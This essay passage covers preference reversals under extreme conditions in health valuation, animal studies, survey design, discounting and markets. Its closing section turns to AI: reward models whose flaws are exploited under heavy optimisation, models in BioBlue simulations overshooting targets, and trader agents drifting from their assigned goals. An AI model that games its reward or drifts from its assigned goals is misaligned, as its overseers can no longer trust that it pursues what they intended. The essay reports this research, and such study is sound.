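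Dolan and Stalmeier, in *The validity of time trade-off values in calculating QALYs*, call the rule of thumb a proportional heuristic. Their data from 91 respondents suggest that people use it, which makes their answers appear to satisfy the QALY model. According to Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, earlier studies that compared a direct choice with a time trade-off reported reversal rates of 74% to 86%. A common explanation is that people who must answer in years give too much weight to the number of years in the question.

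The migraine experiment found the same problem with the standard gamble. In this method, a person considers a gamble between full health and death, and states what chance of full health would make it as good as living with the illness for certain. Of the 48 people who preferred 10 years of migraine to 20, 34 gave answers to the gambles that ranked the 20 years higher.

These 34 people changed their ranking when the question changed, which is evidence of a procedural reversal. The direct choices are evidence of the background reversal, because people who presumably want a longer life in good health preferred a shorter life with severe migraine to a longer one. A researcher who used only the time trade-off or the standard gamble would have missed this preference in most of them and concluded that more life was better for them too.

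Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues found a smaller difference between choices and rankings, even though neither method asks for a number. Depending on the health state, between 1.5% and 33% of answers favoured one option in a choice and the other in a ranking. They suggest that seeing all five durations together makes people think harder about how time and illness interact, much as seeing two candidates together helped people judge 70 computer programs. If so, the higher rates in the rankings are the better guide, but they did not test this explanation.

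### Judging an illness one has never had

Most people in these studies judged from descriptions. Weyler and Gandjour (2011), in *Empirical Validation of Patient versus Population Preferences in Calculating QALYs*, tested whether experience makes a difference by giving 159 people in Germany a description of depression. People who had never been depressed were less likely to have a maximal endurable time than people who had, and when they did have one, they contradicted it more often in their other answers.

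This suggests that people can overlook a reversal if they have never experienced the condition that causes it. If the same is true of other illnesses, surveys of mostly healthy people underestimate how many would reach a limit. Weyler and Gandjour conclude that patients, not the general public, should judge severe states, but they want this confirmed in other countries, with other methods and for other diseases. Both their samples were convenience samples, and people with a history of depression may also differ from others in ways unrelated to having experienced it.

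*Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* combines 30 studies and finds that patients give health states slightly higher values than the public does, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, though studies that used the standard gamble showed no difference. The higher values don't rule out that people who have been ill find a very long illness less bearable than outsiders expect, even if they find an ordinary spell more bearable. Comparing patients with other people can't show how any one person's preferences changed when they fell ill.

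### A need the animal has never felt

Researchers can't make people severely ill to study their preferences, but they can create some bodily needs in animals. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that sodium deficiency is especially useful for this because laboratory animals eat plenty of salt and are almost never deficient. Their first deficiency is therefore far outside their past experience.

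Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a cage. When the first lever appeared, with a distinctive sound, a tube delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as sea water, into the rat's mouth. The second lever was paired with sugar water and the third with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

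The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that cause a strong appetite for salt, and brought out the levers again the next day. The tube delivered nothing at first, so the rats had no chance to learn that salt now tasted good. They still went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, gripped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

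Later that day the rats received the salt solution and licked their lips and paws, as rats do with sweet tastes. Overnight they drank about 20.7 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 ml normally. Five days after the test, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again in the meantime. This drop makes it unlikely that the rats had just become used to the lever.

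Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula. Leaving aside rewards expected later, the pull of the lever is:

r + log κ

The lever's pull on the rat is r + log κ, where r is the value the rat has learned and κ (kappa) represents its bodily state. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the pull equals r. If r is −2, the lever repels the rat until κ reaches about 7.4 and attracts it above that. Fifty trials in the normal state would give a very accurate estimate of r but no information about κ.

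A researcher who knew what salt does in the body could still have predicted the reversal without observing a sodium-depleted rat. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models sodium appetite as a drive that depends on how far the body is from its proper balance. Suppose, for example, that the ideal sodium level is 100 and a drink adds 10. At 100 the drink takes the body further from the ideal, and at 80 it brings the body closer. The switch point is 95, where the drink leaves the body as far above the ideal as it was below.

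These rats had never been short of sodium, but Robinson and Berridge note that wild animals often are, so evolution has presumably equipped rats to respond. Evolution would not have prepared people in this way for a condition that none of their ancestors met. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats normally lick a salty solution less but lick it vigorously when depleted of sodium, and suggests that no other food changes from a punishment to a reward in this way. Hunger makes food more attractive but doesn't usually make a disliked thing desirable.

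The kind of test also mattered. In earlier experiments, rats that had learned to do something to get salt did not do it more when they became depleted until they had tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge think that these rats relied on their memory of how salt had tasted, while the lever triggered a fresh response to saltiness. People who answer a questionnaire about a need they have never felt may be in a similar position to the rats relying on memory. If so, even sincere answers could fail to predict what they would do.

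### What respondents fill in

Another weakness of questionnaires is that someone who reads about one unusual condition may change their beliefs about many others. The rat experiment avoids this because an experimenter can lower a rat's sodium and leave the cage as it was. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) studies this problem in political surveys. Two versions of a question are information equivalent if they differ only in what respondents believe about the feature under study. If respondents also believe different things about the background, a difference in their answers may be due to those beliefs.

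In 2015 Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, covering ten features that the short description left open, such as its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. The two groups gave different answers on all ten. Those who read that the country was a democracy were more likely, for example, to think that it had been rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States.

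So nobody was comparing two countries that were alike except for their government. Respondents seem to have filled the gaps with what usually goes together in the real world, which is sensible when someone wants to understand a story but defeats the purpose of holding other things equal. Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Telling people that the situation was general, and not about a real country, made almost no difference.
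- Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength brought beliefs about those features and closely related ones closer together, but not beliefs about its region or religion.
- Giving a nearly random cause for the difference worked best. In this version, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived, and the democracy with him, or died, and the army took over.

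The conclusion held in this case, because people were less willing to attack a democracy in all three versions of the story. But the random cause does not always keep respondents' other beliefs the same. In a survey about subsidized childcare, respondents who learned that they had won a lottery for a place still formed different beliefs about the company from those who learned that they had lost. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the winners may have assumed there were many places and the losers that there were few.

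Some participants in health surveys also assume conditions that the descriptions don't state. Peasgood and colleagues found that some assumed medication would relieve the pain described, and some hoped for medical breakthroughs. Someone who expects a cure within 20 years might choose to live 20 years in extreme pain rather than one, even though they would choose one year if they believed the pain would never ease. Their answer would not show that there is a limit to how long they would want to live with unrelieved pain.

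Unstated assumptions can make it look as if people find a terrible state bearable for a limited time. Many participants wanted a few weeks to say goodbye and put their affairs in order. Someone who thinks every day in the state is bad, but wants three weeks for goodbyes, will prefer three weeks in it to either immediate death or a year in it. Someone who finds the state bearable for only three weeks would have the same preferences. Participants also made different assumptions about "immediate death", with some picturing a sudden heart attack and others a period of palliative care. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, therefore recommend basing the scale on how long people live instead of on a comparison with immediate death.

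Extreme conditions make this worse, because a bigger departure from normal implies more about everything else. If people were asked what they would do on the walk home if malaria had killed 99.999% of humanity, some would assume that the friend due at six was dead, and others that the streets were dangerous. A researcher could add that the friend is alive and the streets are safe, but each addition makes the story harder to believe. Dafoe and colleagues call this the plausibility constraint. They could not think of a believable accident that would leave a country resembling either Belgium or Egypt, and in their survey every version of the story made people think of the Middle East and North Africa much more than of Western Europe.

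A survey can therefore measure how people respond to an extreme condition together with whatever they think would accompany it. That may be enough to predict what people will say about a proposal, but to find out whether the condition itself reverses a preference, the researcher also has to ask what else respondents assumed. Only 14% of the survey experiments based on imagined scenarios that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed contained any sign that the researchers were aware of this problem.

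### Answers made up on the spot

All of this assumes that people already have preferences about the conditions in question. They might instead form them only when asked, from whatever comes to mind. If so, a respondent's maximal endurable time would be a product of the interview.

*Extreme malleability of preferences* (Vosgerau and Peer, 2019) looks for people who value the same thing positively in one condition and negatively in another. Vosgerau and Peer argue that an ordinary reversal between two options is not enough to show that people construct their preferences. In two experiments that gave participants a financial reason to answer honestly, people paid money to enter one gamble and then demanded payment to enter another with the same outcomes and probabilities. Vosgerau and Peer limit their conclusion to risky decisions.

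In the Spanish study, people set a limit forty times as often for extreme pain as for moderate anxiety, and they chose a shorter duration as the state got worse. If a preference can change sign when nothing about the gamble has changed, a change of sign between two health states could also be meaningless, but people who were inventing a limit each time would have no reason to follow severity so closely.

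Choices and rankings in that study rarely disagreed for the mildest state (1.5%) or the worst (6.2%), and disagreed most often (33%) for the state with moderate pain and extreme anxiety. The gambler who wavered only when the prize was close to his switch point showed the same pattern. People who are nearly indifferent between 24 and 38 years in a state will often give different answers on different days. That would make the exact position of the limit unreliable without casting doubt on whether there is one. But Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues didn't repeat either task, so they can't separate this wavering from the effect of changing the question.

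People are more likely to construct their preferences when they have no experience to draw on. This would explain why people who had never been depressed contradicted themselves more in Weyler and Gandjour's study. One of the Australian participants, whom the interviewer thought engaged and thoughtful, preferred three years in the worst possible health to immediate death, but preferred immediate death to six months in a less severe state. They had been thinking about their family in the first case and about the quickness of a heart attack in the second. Peasgood and colleagues warn against discarding such answers as careless, because the participant had considered both. But a researcher who had asked only one of the two questions would have been confident in a misleading result.

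A preference formed on the spot can still be predictable. Robinson and Berridge argue that the rats' desire for the salt lever was also new, and that the rats formed it when they saw the lever, based on a remembered taste and the current state of their bodies. The desire appeared in essentially every rat and faded when their sodium levels recovered. To find out whether a maximal endurable time is equally predictable, researchers would have to ask healthy people for their limits and ask again once some of them had become ill.

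## Public valuation rules outside their usual range

Governments can't ask the public about every bridge, hospital and flood barrier, so officials value them with standard rules. Analysts also often treat market prices as measures of value. Both ways of specifying value depend on assumptions about normal conditions. They may assume that people will keep getting richer, that a loss will be small compared with what remains, or that anyone with too much of something can throw it away.

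### How growth sets the discount rate

To compare future benefits with present ones, officials shrink the future ones by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, the discount rate. At a rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t. Many governments base the rate on a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = d + hg

Here d is pure time preference, the discount for lateness alone, and g is the annual growth of consumption per person. The number h measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If h is 2, a 1% rise in someone's consumption makes an extra pound worth about 2% less to them.

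If d is 1% and h is 2, growth of 2% gives a discount rate of 5%, and a decline of 1% gives a rate of −1%. Suppose an official must choose between a benefit of 100 now and one of 150 in fifty years, both adjusted for inflation.

| Consumption growth | Discount rate | Present value of 150 in fifty years | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 5% | 13 | 100 now |
| −1% a year | −1% | 248 | 150 later |

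If consumption grows by 2% a year for fifty years, people end up consuming 2.7 times as much as today, and an extra pound is worth about a seventh as much as it is now. If consumption falls by 1% a year instead, they consume 40% less, and an extra pound is worth 2.7 times as much. Pure time preference multiplies both values by about 0.6, so after the decline an extra pound is still worth more than one today.

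Someone who prefers a benefit of 100 now to one of 150 in fifty years is comparing amounts and dates, with consumption growth as a background variable. The Ramsey rule sets the discount rate equal to a constant plus a multiple of that growth. The two benefits are equally good at a discount rate of about 0.8%, which corresponds to consumption shrinking by 0.1% a year. If consumption shrinks faster than that, the later benefit is better, even though the discount rate stays positive until the decline reaches 0.5% a year.

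### What British officials assume about catastrophe

HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (February 2026) sets a standard discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years. Pure time preference contributes 0.5%, and growth of 2% with h equal to 1 contributes another 2%. The remaining 1% is for "catastrophic risk", which covers disruptions unconnected with the project, such as natural disasters. This 1% also includes a small premium because a project's benefits usually rise and fall with people's incomes.

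The guidance assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year and gives no discount rate for falling consumption. An official who put a 1% annual decline into the same formula would get a rate of 0.5%. A benefit of 150 in fifty years would then be worth 117 today, more than a benefit of 100 now. With the official discount factors, it is worth about 30. The Treasury does acknowledge that growth and catastrophic risk differ between countries, so it tells officials who appraise overseas aid to ask the Foreign Office whether another rate would be more suitable.

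The risk of catastrophe can raise or lower the discount rate, depending on what the catastrophe would destroy. If an earthquake flattens a new bridge, nobody gets the later benefits, so officials should allow for that risk by using a higher rate, which makes those benefits count for less. If a depression leaves the bridge standing but makes its users poor, each pound they save by crossing it matters more, which is a reason for a lower rate.

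In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) add the second effect to the formula. They keep d at 0.5%, lower growth to 1.5%, and raise h to 1.25. They then subtract 0.5 percentage points for rare disasters, including deep recessions, which gives 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines, they settle on 2% for benefits that carry no risk. They add 1 percentage point for an ordinary project, because its benefits tend to be lower when people are poorer.

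Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 percentage points instead for what they call social insurance projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which deliver little in most years but are extremely useful in a disaster. This makes the rate 1.5%. In their full schedules, both this rate and the ordinary one fall by half a percentage point after year 30. A benefit of 150 in fifty years is then worth about 38 today if it comes from an ordinary project and 79 if it comes from a social insurance project. The adjustment roughly doubles the value of the later benefit but does not reverse the choice.

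Those rates are for a society that expects to grow and faces a small chance of disaster. They would be too high once a long decline had begun. To deal with that case, Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury review the rate at least every five years, and sooner if growth forecasts change substantially or yields on inflation-linked government bonds stay negative for a sustained period.

The government has since lowered the headline rate to 3% and promised a review every five years, according to University of York (2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Regular reviews would be an improvement, since the 2% growth figure in the February guidance was the average for 1949 to 1999. But a review can't undo decisions officials made under the old rate, such as not building a flood barrier.

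Some projects could also change growth. Freeman and Groom give this as one reason not to use a standard rate for "transformational" projects, and recommend analysing each project's effects on welfare in detail. In IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a group of British actuaries likewise asks whether tools designed for incremental decisions are good enough for projects meant to cause fundamental change. If a project would raise growth from 1% to 2%, the official can't hold growth equal when comparing the country with and without the project, and the Ramsey rule gives a different rate for each case.

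### The dispute over negative rates

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, argue that a rate below zero may be right for the long-run effects of climate policy, even though nobody knows that consumption will fall, partly because growth is uncertain. Suppose growth of 2% and a decline of 1% are equally likely, so that the discount rate is either 5% or −1%. An official choosing between a benefit of 100 now and one of 150 in fifty years should average the later benefit's present value at each rate. Those values are 13 and 248, and their average is about 131, so the later benefit is worth more. It would still be worth more if the chance of decline were only 40%. Averaging the two rates instead would give a rate of 2%, at which the later benefit is worth only 56.

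The bad case matters more over longer horizons, because growth makes a distant benefit almost worthless in the good case, leaving nearly all of its average value to come from the bad one. The single discount rate that gives the correct average is about 0.3% over 50 years, −0.3% over 100 years and −0.7% over 200 years, and it approaches −1% as the horizon lengthens further.

Climate policies also have higher returns in bad climate scenarios. In one example, two projects each have an even chance of paying 300 or nothing in fifty years. The one that pays only if the economy has grown has a present value of 13, while the one that pays only if it has shrunk has a present value of 248. Freeman and Groom use the same reasoning for social insurance, but their rate stays above zero because they think a long decline is much less likely than in this example.

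The discount rate also depends on whose consumption is counted. Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that the long-run rate should focus on the worst case for the most disadvantaged populations. A country's average consumption could grow by 2% a year while its poorest farmers lose 1% a year to drought. If a policy mainly benefits those farmers, discounting the benefit at a rate based on the national average means valuing it as though they were getting richer.

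Other economists want to use the market rate of return, because a government could invest the money instead. If 100 earns 2% a year above inflation, it grows to 269 in fifty years, and the government could give the same people that amount instead of the project's 150. This is a strong argument against the project if the investment is available. But a later government may spend the fund on something else, and an investment that earns 2% in a growing economy may fail in a shrinking one. The market rate also has a usual range of conditions, and the people who most need the 269 may live outside that range.

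Freeman and Groom think the two approaches should usually give similar answers. In June 2026, British inflation-linked bonds yielded about 2%, close to their estimate. They regard a persistent gap as a sign that growth forecasts may be wrong, so negative yields would prompt a review.

Economic Logic's blog post *A negative discount rate for climate* (2012) raises a different objection. With a negative rate, an endless stream of benefits has a finite present value only if the benefits shrink faster than the rate inflates them. At −1%, a benefit of 1 a year is worth 173 over the first century, and the total keeps growing without limit. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add up benefits for ever, but it does not affect the choice between 100 now and 150 in fifty years, and it is not evidence that future people will be rich.

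Part of the dispute is over whether to account for scarcity in the discount rate or in prices. In a 2021 paper quoted in *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return*, Robert Costanza and colleagues suggest a negative discount rate for goods that rely almost entirely on natural capital, meaning assets such as forests and fisheries. Freeman and Groom would keep the ordinary rate and raise the price of such goods each year as they become scarcer. If the price of clean water rises by 4% a year and the discount rate is 3%, a litre in the future has a higher present value than a litre today, just as it would with a constant price and a rate of about −1%. Both methods require officials to predict how scarce water will become.

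### Prices for small losses and the value of everything

Costanza had led a much more famous attempt to value nature. In *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital* (1997), he and his colleagues estimated the yearly value of 17 services that ecosystems provide, including pollination, flood control and water supply. They collected estimates of what these services were worth, worked out a value per hectare for each type of environment, and multiplied it by the number of hectares in the world. The total was between $16 trillion and $54 trillion a year, with an average of $33 trillion, when the world's gross national product was about $18 trillion.

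The value of a hectare depends on how many hectares are left. The same applies to water. Suppose a household uses 200 litres a day at 0.3p a litre, and the value of one more litre is inversely proportional to the number of litres it has. The price is then an accurate guide to the loss of a single litre, but not to larger losses.

| Litres left | Loss valued at the current price | Loss to the household |
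|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.3p | 0.3p |
| 100 | 30p | 42p |
| 20 | 54p | £1.38 |
| 2 | 59p | £2.76 |
| 0 | 60p | No limit |

An official who applied the price to every loss would cut off the household's water completely for a benefit of £1 a day. The household would accept £1 for losing half its water but not for losing all of it. Its preference for the money over the water therefore reverses as the loss grows, and the official's rule doesn't account for this.

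In 1998 the economist Michael Toman called the $33 trillion figure "a serious underestimate of infinity". No payment could compensate for losing all ecosystems, because without them there would be no people and no economy. The figure is also nearly twice what everyone in the world earned, so people couldn't pay that much to keep them.

Costanza and colleagues had conceded the main point in the original paper, writing that the total value of ecosystems to the economy is in one sense infinite and that they were estimating the value of small changes. They also called their total a minimum and expected the values to rise as ecosystems became scarcer. They explained that the total could exceed world income because most of the services lie outside the market, and they thought prices everywhere would be very different if people had to pay for them.

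The arithmetic behind the defence is sound. National income is also a sum of prices multiplied by quantities, and nobody thinks a country could sell all its food for the amount that food adds to that sum. The value of a hectare of wetland can help a council decide whether to drain one marsh. But the total does not correspond to any choice that someone could make, and a reader who sees $33 trillion next to $18 trillion will easily mistake it for the price of the whole. Toman rightly objects to that reading.

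Freeman and Groom set a similar boundary for official appraisals. By default, they would raise the prices of ecosystem services in line with incomes. Where nothing can replace what is lost, they recommend an alternative such as the method the Treasury already uses for carbon. For biodiversity, the government would set a target and use the cost of meeting it as the price. This avoids estimating what a total loss would be worth, although the government still has to choose the target. For irreversible losses such as extinction, they prefer methods that include the value of keeping an option open.

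### When people pay to get rid of things

Economists often assume that more of a good is never worse. The usual justification is free disposal, the ability to throw away whatever one doesn't want at no cost. If disposal costs k per unit, an extra unit can be worth as little as −k, and its owner will pay up to k for someone to take it away.

The price of American crude oil for May delivery fell below zero on 20 April 2020, the day before the contract expired. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, and anyone who still holds one when it expires must take delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma. The pandemic had cut demand for fuel, the tanks at Cushing were filling up, and other firms had already leased much of the remaining space. Traders with nowhere to store the oil had to sell their contracts, but few buyers were left. The price closed at −$37.63 a barrel, so the seller of one contract paid the buyer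 $37,630.

On the same day, the contract for June delivery closed at $20.43. Traders still considered oil useful, since they would pay for the same oil at the same place a month later. A barrel in May was a liability for a trader without a tank, but a trader with an empty one could collect $37.63 for taking the barrel, agree to sell it in June for $20.43, and keep $58.06 less the cost of storage.

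This contract had traded since 1983 and had never closed below zero. A model built from those 37 years of prices would have had no negative prices in its data, and some models could not represent one. A standard formula for pricing oil options uses the logarithm of the oil price, which is undefined for negative numbers. Two days later, CME, which runs the exchange, switched to a formula that allows negative prices. But people who thought about storage could see the possibility in advance, and CME had told traders earlier in April that its systems could handle prices below zero.

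Negative prices are much more common for electricity because supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment and storage is limited. Germany's Federal Network Agency counted 573 hours of negative wholesale prices in 2025, about 6.5% of the year, up from 457 hours in 2024. Prices typically fall below zero when sun and wind are plentiful and demand is low.

Some power stations keep running when the electricity price is negative because stopping is expensive. Suppose a 100-megawatt plant spends €40 on fuel for each megawatt-hour, and the price is −€30 per megawatt-hour for five hours. Keeping the plant running through those hours costs the owner €35,000. If shutting down and restarting would cost €40,000, the owner loses less by running the plant and paying buyers to take the power.

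Subsidies can also cause negative prices. A wind farm's operator can stop the turbines at almost no cost, but if it receives a subsidy of €60 for every megawatt-hour sold, it makes money at any price above −€60. A price of −€50 would then result from the subsidy, and would not show that anybody was worse off for having the electricity. Many older rooftop solar panels in Germany also earn a fixed payment whatever the market price, so their owners have no reason to switch them off.

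### What a price can show about preference

A trade at a given price is evidence that the buyer preferred the good to the money and the seller preferred the money to the good, under the conditions each faced. The oil price of −$37.63 a barrel shows that some sellers would rather pay that much than take a barrel they could not store. It doesn't show how much more they would have paid, or what a refinery with spare tanks thought a barrel was worth.

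An analyst also cannot tell from a negative price alone which condition produced it. A full tank, a costly restart and a subsidy can all push a price below zero, but the remedies differ. More storage would help the oil trader and the power station. If the subsidy is the only cause, changing its terms would be enough.

Prices also leave out people who don't trade. A German household on a fixed tariff pays the same for electricity at noon on a sunny Sunday as on a winter evening, so its use of power is little evidence of how it would respond to a negative price. People who will live through a decline in fifty years can't bid for a flood barrier today. The market rate of return depends on what present savers and borrowers expect, and if they expect growth, it will be too high for a future in which consumption falls.

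## Tests on trained AI systems

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that treats the reward an engineer writes for a machine as evidence about what people want under particular conditions. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalizes grass. Her preference for the shorter route would reverse if that route crossed lava, but she doesn't think of lava when she writes the reward, and a robot that takes it literally may drive into the lava.

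### Reading a reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as a clue to what she wants, not as a definition of it. The robot considers many candidates for her true reward. It assumes that she probably wrote something that works well in the environment she had in mind, the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the average true value a robot would achieve in the training environment by following the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards.

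Suppose one candidate reward function gives grass a high value. A robot following Alice's written reward would avoid grass and score badly under that candidate, so the candidate is unlikely. Three other candidates match her written reward on dirt and grass but set the value of lava at −10, 0 and 10. The training environment contains no lava, so all three lead to the same routes there, and her written reward is no evidence for one over another. The robot therefore becomes fairly sure about the value of grass but stays unsure about lava.

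The robot still has to choose a route. The three lava values average zero, so a robot that used the average would treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each square of the map by its worst candidate value, which is −10 for lava, so the robot goes around it.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava, but Alice, its designer, had not given lava a meaningful value. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. When the sensors disagreed, they headed for a target that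 both sensors recognized. Armstrong's pictures, in which the smile and the word "happy" no longer appear together, pose the same problem as the disagreeing sensors.

In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each square. When Alice's reward was a formula fitted to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, the method worked about as well as before. When her reward instead relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as a target.

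Alice was a simulation too, so the results don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real engineers make. The robot's candidate rewards must also include the true reward or something close to it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that these candidates can differ from the rewards the designer could choose from, so the robot can at least consider values that Alice couldn't write down.

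Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of judging by the worst case, which is that the robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The robot also needs something safe to fall back on. In their preliminary tests, the best version compared each route with what the robot would normally have met in training. They suggest that this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. In a more extreme situation, the usual behavior may be dangerous, as when an office worker takes the lift out of habit during a fire.

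### Rankings learned from comparisons

Developers of language models often base the reward on people's choices instead of writing it themselves. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The comparisons come from particular people, topics and questions, so the scores also have a standard range of background conditions.

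*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones. The strong models could do well on new comparisons from the training dataset but badly on other preference datasets, possibly in part because training moves a model towards features that matter only in the training dataset. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's internal representations improved results on other datasets.

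A dataset can also leave out some kinds of people. Some developers train a separate reward model for each known group, but *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that this fails for a newcomer whose preferences match no group in the data. The paper proposes a model that adjusts its scores using a few of the newcomer's choices.

*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark that compares 24 versions of reward models across diverse preferences, partly by testing whether a model ranks four answers in the same order when someone rephrases the request. A change in order would be a procedural reversal, because only the wording has changed. The benchmark scores this consistency separately from accuracy, since a model can put the right answer first and still reorder the rest.

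None of these tests raises a background condition step by step, as the Spanish researchers did with years of illness. They can show that a learned ranking fails on a different dataset, but they can't identify the level at which a preference reverses.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons also poorly predicts what happens when a language model searches hard for high scores. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers is bad but gets a far too high score from a reward model. A random pair would include such an answer only about 0.2% of the time, so these errors would barely affect the results of a test on pairs. But if a program generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that the pool contains at least one of these bad answers, and the program will probably select it. This is one way extremal Goodhart can arise.

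Developers can combine several reward models, so that an answer has to exploit flaws in more than one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), summarizing earlier research, says that this makes reward models more robust but leaves some exploitable blind spots.

### When nearly everyone agrees

Reward models can also be fragile when people's preferences are very strong. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score s and predicts that people will prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))). *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) works out what this implies for comparisons missing from the data.

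The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Under this model, the odds that A beats C are the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. If A beats B with probability 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) and B beats C with probability 0.01 (odds of 1 to 99), the product is 1, so the model predicts that A beats C half the time. If the first probability rises to 0.999, its odds become 999 to 1, the product becomes about 10, and the predicted probability that A beats C becomes 0.91.

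| A beats B | B beats C | Prediction: A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.609 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The first probability rises by 0.009 in both halves of the table, but only the strong preferences produce a large change. In 1,000 comparisons, the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is nine answers.

Suppose a patient asks about a medicine. Answer A tells them to see a doctor, answer B gives a dangerous dose, and answer C explains the safe dose. Nearly everyone prefers both A and C to B, but nobody has compared A with C. Whether the model ranks the cautious answer above the informative one could then depend on how many people chose B by mistake in each comparison.

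Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether a language model behaves similarly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one dataset, dogs beat cats 99% of the time, the share of comparisons in which cats beat birds varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no comparison involved dogs and birds. They repeated this with the animals in every order, and asked each trained model for its preference 200 times. Some learned preferences jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a fairly small change in the data. Some jumps occurred where the formula does not predict one. Xu and Kankanhalli think the model's existing biases about animals or difficulties in training may explain this.

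They conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or make the strongest preferences in the data weaker than people's real ones. Asking people to rank three or more options at once would also help but costs more. The simplest remedy for the patient's question is to ask some people to compare A with C.

This result concerns extreme strengths of preference, not extreme circumstances. The prediction can change even if every comparison involves ordinary circumstances and no preference reverses.

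### Goals with a best level

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models goals for which more is not always better. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in simple text simulations of 100 steps, and ran each simulation ten times. In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes raised or lowered it. After each step the model saw its reward, which fell if the quantity went too far in either direction.

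Both models largely succeeded when they had one target. With two independent targets, they often did well at first and then pushed one quantity far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 10 units to the second quantity, then 15, 20 and 25, although that quantity was already about 300 above its target. By step 99, the model was adding 325 at a time and the second quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target, while the first was still within about 10 of its own.

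In another simulation, the models divided ten units per step between two goals, and each additional unit given to a goal was worth less than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku started one run by splitting the units fairly evenly, but by step 11 it was giving them all to the first goal, which ended with 1,076 units to the second's 154. Telling the models to balance the goals helped considerably, but some runs still went wrong.

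Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that language models have an underlying bias towards maximizing one thing without limit. A more modest explanation they offer is that the models increasingly copy their own earlier actions. A program trained to predict what comes next can easily continue the sequence 10, 15, 20, 25. Copying would also account for failures that don't maximize anything. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku used only the amounts 0 and 7 for a while. In another, GPT-4o mini repeatedly cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units when it could have taken a steady amount.

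The paper gives examples of failures but no overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same research, explains that averages would hide the pattern because the runs fail at different times and favour different goals. That is a good reason to look at individual runs, but a count of the failed runs would not have hidden the pattern. Without that count, the examples show that these failures happen but not how often. Newer models may also behave differently.

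Tests with simulated stock traders also suggest that an agent's history matters. *Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift in language models, found that agents that had spent longer pursuing a different goal later stated goals further from the assigned one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models drift less in the original test, but many still drift when they take over from an agent that has already drifted. More explicit instructions helped some models, though the benefit varied by model family.

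### Wrong objective or failed learning

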